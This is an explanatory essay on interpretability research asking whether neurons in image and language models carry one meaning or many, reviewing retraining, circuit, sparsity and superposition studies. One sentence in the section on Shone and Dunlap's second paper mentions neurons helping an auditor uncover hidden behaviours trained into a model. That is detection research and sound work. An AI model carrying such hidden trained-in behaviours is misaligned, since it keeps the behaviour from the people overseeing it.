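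### InceptionV1 retrained

Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this partly to weak tools and partly to the architecture, which made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

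Better tools alone do not explain the improvement, because the deep layers were still messy when he retrained the original architecture. Extra capacity does not explain it either, which is a problem for the idea that the old neurons were mixed simply because the network had too few of them. However, the new architecture may have changed which features the last layer has to represent, so the comparison does not hold everything else constant.

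He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. In a harsher test, the team cut one of InceptionV1's earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons remained interpretable, but each covered more. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

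These results conflict with the 2022 toy model less than they seem to. When the toy model had too few dimensions for common, correlated features, it merged them, much as the small image networks merged different cars or curves. Curves occur in nearly every photograph, so the toy model would predict little superposition in a layer of curve detectors. A more demanding test would be to make a layer that represents many rare and unrelated features much narrower.

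### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and extends it to something related, and that extension can then lead to further extensions. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things.

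The idea goes back to the study of CLIP, which suggested that conjoined neurons, such as the one for Philadelphia and the Philippines, might be left over from early training. Cammarata had not watched neurons grow during training at that time, but he has since, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even the neurons that were hardest to interpret in the retrained original InceptionV1 were growing into neighbouring territory.

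By this account, the features that share a neuron are evidence of how the network learned. If the network instead combined features only because they rarely interfere, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, and we could learn little from the choice. Even if the account is right, later layers still need other neurons to work out which feature is present, so that the model doesn't treat "do it yourself" as a word containing "iy".

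One neuron can also come to represent unrelated features by chance. In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues showed that this can happen even when a network has more than enough neurons for all its features. Random initial weights make some neurons respond slightly to two features. Training can then strengthen both responses, for instance under a penalty that favours sparse activations.

The arithmetic is the same as for shared birthdays. If each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

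(100 × 99 / 2) / 1,000 ≈ 5.

Even with ten neurons per feature, a network can still mix features in one neuron by accident. Widening the network should separate features that share a neuron for lack of space, but it removes chance mixtures only slowly. Retraining from a different random start should produce different chance mixtures, while mixtures that arose because the features have related meanings should be more likely to recur. Researchers could compare networks with different widths and random starts to find out why a particular neuron is mixed.

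### One main job per pole

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates in the essay that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's automated project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

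A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Modern language models such as Qwen mostly use gated neurons, which calculate two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combine them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u.

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u = 2 and −5.7 if u = −2. With g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.28. A gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and each sign may have its own meaning.

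Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes networks look less polysemantic than counting whole neurons would. If 90 per cent of poles had one main function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main function in only 81 per cent of neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated functions, one for each sign. In the toy model, two unrelated features at opposite ends of a line form an opposed pair, the simplest form of superposition. The two poles of the old cat neuron, pointed and round shapes, look more like the ends of one scale. What the estimate implies about superposition depends on how many pairs of poles are related in this way.

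The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting weaker activations adds more functions per neuron, though Cammarata says these are mostly related. In smaller samples the team examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations.

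The toy neurons with one primary feature and several weaker ones would also pass a test that uses only strong activations. The disagreement is therefore about the weak responses, which should often be unrelated if neurons share features as in the toy model. It is hard to judge whether responses are unrelated. The team's tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against treating any single cleanliness score as precise.

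### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Earlier in the year, Arora and colleagues had published a more controlled comparison in their study of neuron circuits. They looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence types, they estimated how much every neuron contributed on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested the result on 40 new pairs.

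To test a circuit, they kept its neurons active and fixed all others at their average values. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this gap falls to 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and keeping the others active. If a gap of only 0.2 remains, little of the relevant computation happens outside the circuit.

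Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring an MLP layer's output after its compression back to the residual stream, where individual coordinates need not mean anything. Measuring the neurons before compression made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating contributions then closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder latents. About 200 neurons were enough for an almost perfect result, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

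Arora and colleagues also traced how the model, given a city, names the capital of that city's state. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. A practical advantage of neurons is that they are the model's own units, so analyzing them introduces no reconstruction error.

The study shows that neurons can do one of the main jobs researchers had built dictionaries for, but a small circuit does not prove that each of its neurons has only one meaning. A neuron that tracks plural subjects in these sentences could do something unrelated in a chemistry textbook, and the test would not detect it. The toy model also predicted that superposition would be hard to notice on a narrow subject.

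### Removing weak activations

In Goodfire's second paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a wider range of text. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the router's chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

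If weak activations contain many secondary features, as in the toy model, losing those features seems to do the network little harm on average. But a small average increase in loss can include severe damage to rare features. A 2.9 per cent increase could be spread evenly over all tokens, or the loss could almost quadruple on one token in a hundred and stay the same on the others. Superposition is supposed to be most useful for rare features, so the distribution of the damage matters as much as its average.

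Tigges and colleagues then changed the question from what activates a neuron to what it does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Two apparently unrelated texts belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were genuinely polysemantic, but these usually had few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

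AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by experimenting with it, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A model that read only the description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- It could predict strong activations token by token well enough to undo 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
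- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the weakest evidence, because random text is easy to rule out. A description as vague as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other writing, even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. The synthetic text is a harder test, since the description has to work on new examples. The predictions are also most accurate for strong activations, so they provide less evidence about weak responses, which are the subject of much of the dispute.

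### What neurons add to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working with Anthropic, studied polysemantic neurons through their outputs. An MLP neuron may respond to many things, but it can only add one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, then checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

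One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, although its inputs alone would make it look polysemantic. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This conflicts with one detail of the 2022 toy models. In the network that computed absolute values, a neuron shared by two features wrote to both of their outputs whenever it was active. If Llama's neurons worked the same way, many should add two unrelated concepts at once. However, the result depends on the J-lens detecting both parts of an output, even if one is weak or hard to put into words.

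Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron for "John" can contribute to several facts without containing any of them. Combinations of such neurons could distinguish many more facts than there are neurons, so a large store of facts does not by itself prove that unrelated features share neurons.

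In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Because neurons require no extra training or labels, they are attractive even where a trained classifier is more accurate.

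### A smaller share, but more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters: 17 ordinary (dense) models and six mixtures of experts. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

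In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3, for example. But the number of neurons grew 36-fold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, much more than enough to outweigh the falling share:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
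| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons, because that circuit explained only the contrast between a singular and a plural verb, while these neurons have to preserve the model's whole prediction. The numbers also do not show that the neurons have several meanings, since a large model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons with one meaning each. But having so many neurons to account for makes it harder to explain everything a large model does on even one token.

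The group also found that Goodfire's method understates how many neurons its model needs. The 92.2 per cent figure excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12 per cent, still less than in the largest Gemma 3 model.

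Expert routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives only French text will be active only on French text, whatever else it might respond to. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

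### Which texts and which concepts

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the text researchers use to study it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to follow one clear pattern in one collection of text but a different pattern in another. A researcher who used only the first collection would have concluded that the neuron had a single meaning.

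The LessWrong author testingthewaters raised the same concern about Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so an explanation needs to hold on unusual inputs. The post proposes testing explanations on nonsense, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. At a minimum, it argues, an explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

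Other critics thought the essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies formal ways to understand AI systems, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Even if that figure is right, most neurons could still be easy to describe, because a list of what each neuron does is only a small part of an explanation of how they produce an answer together.

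So far the results support a narrower conclusion than the one in the essay's title. Most strong activations in several modern models seem to have a describable role, and the famous examples from InceptionV1 are poor evidence for superposition. How clean the neurons look depends on how researchers treat signs and weak activations, which texts they use, and what they count as one concept. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

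### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. With 112 output vectors for every dimension, most of the neurons' outputs would have to overlap with others.

This is a count of output vectors, and it does not prove that the stream holds 458,752 features, or even more than 4,096. Many neurons may write in the same direction. If 112 neurons wrote along each of 4,096 perpendicular directions, the count would be the same and there would be no superposition. The facts that Shone and Dunlap traced involved many neurons with related outputs, so some repetition is likely. Neurons are also not all active at once, and later layers can remove what earlier layers wrote.

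Shi and colleagues treat the overlap between directions and the recovery of features as separate tests, because directions can overlap without allowing accurate recovery. For Llama, one could take more than 4,096 neurons with clearly different outputs and test whether a decoder can recover the strength of each neuron's contribution from the residual stream.

Linda Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably take more work than it was worth, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's weights into separate components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were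 neurons. This is evidence against heavy sharing of neurons if the method does not miss or merge components.

If this division is right, clean neurons will still have interference weights, or spurious connections, between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the low-dimensional stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features were never used in millions of tokens, because the features they linked never occurred together.

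Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of an earlier and a later MLP neuron, but the vectors these neurons use to read from and write to the residual stream contain fewer than 6 billion numbers in total. Training therefore cannot set the connection between each pair independently, so some connections will be side effects of others. To separate these from useful connections, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer small enough to examine, and scored each connection by how strongly it affected the model's output and whether that effect helped.
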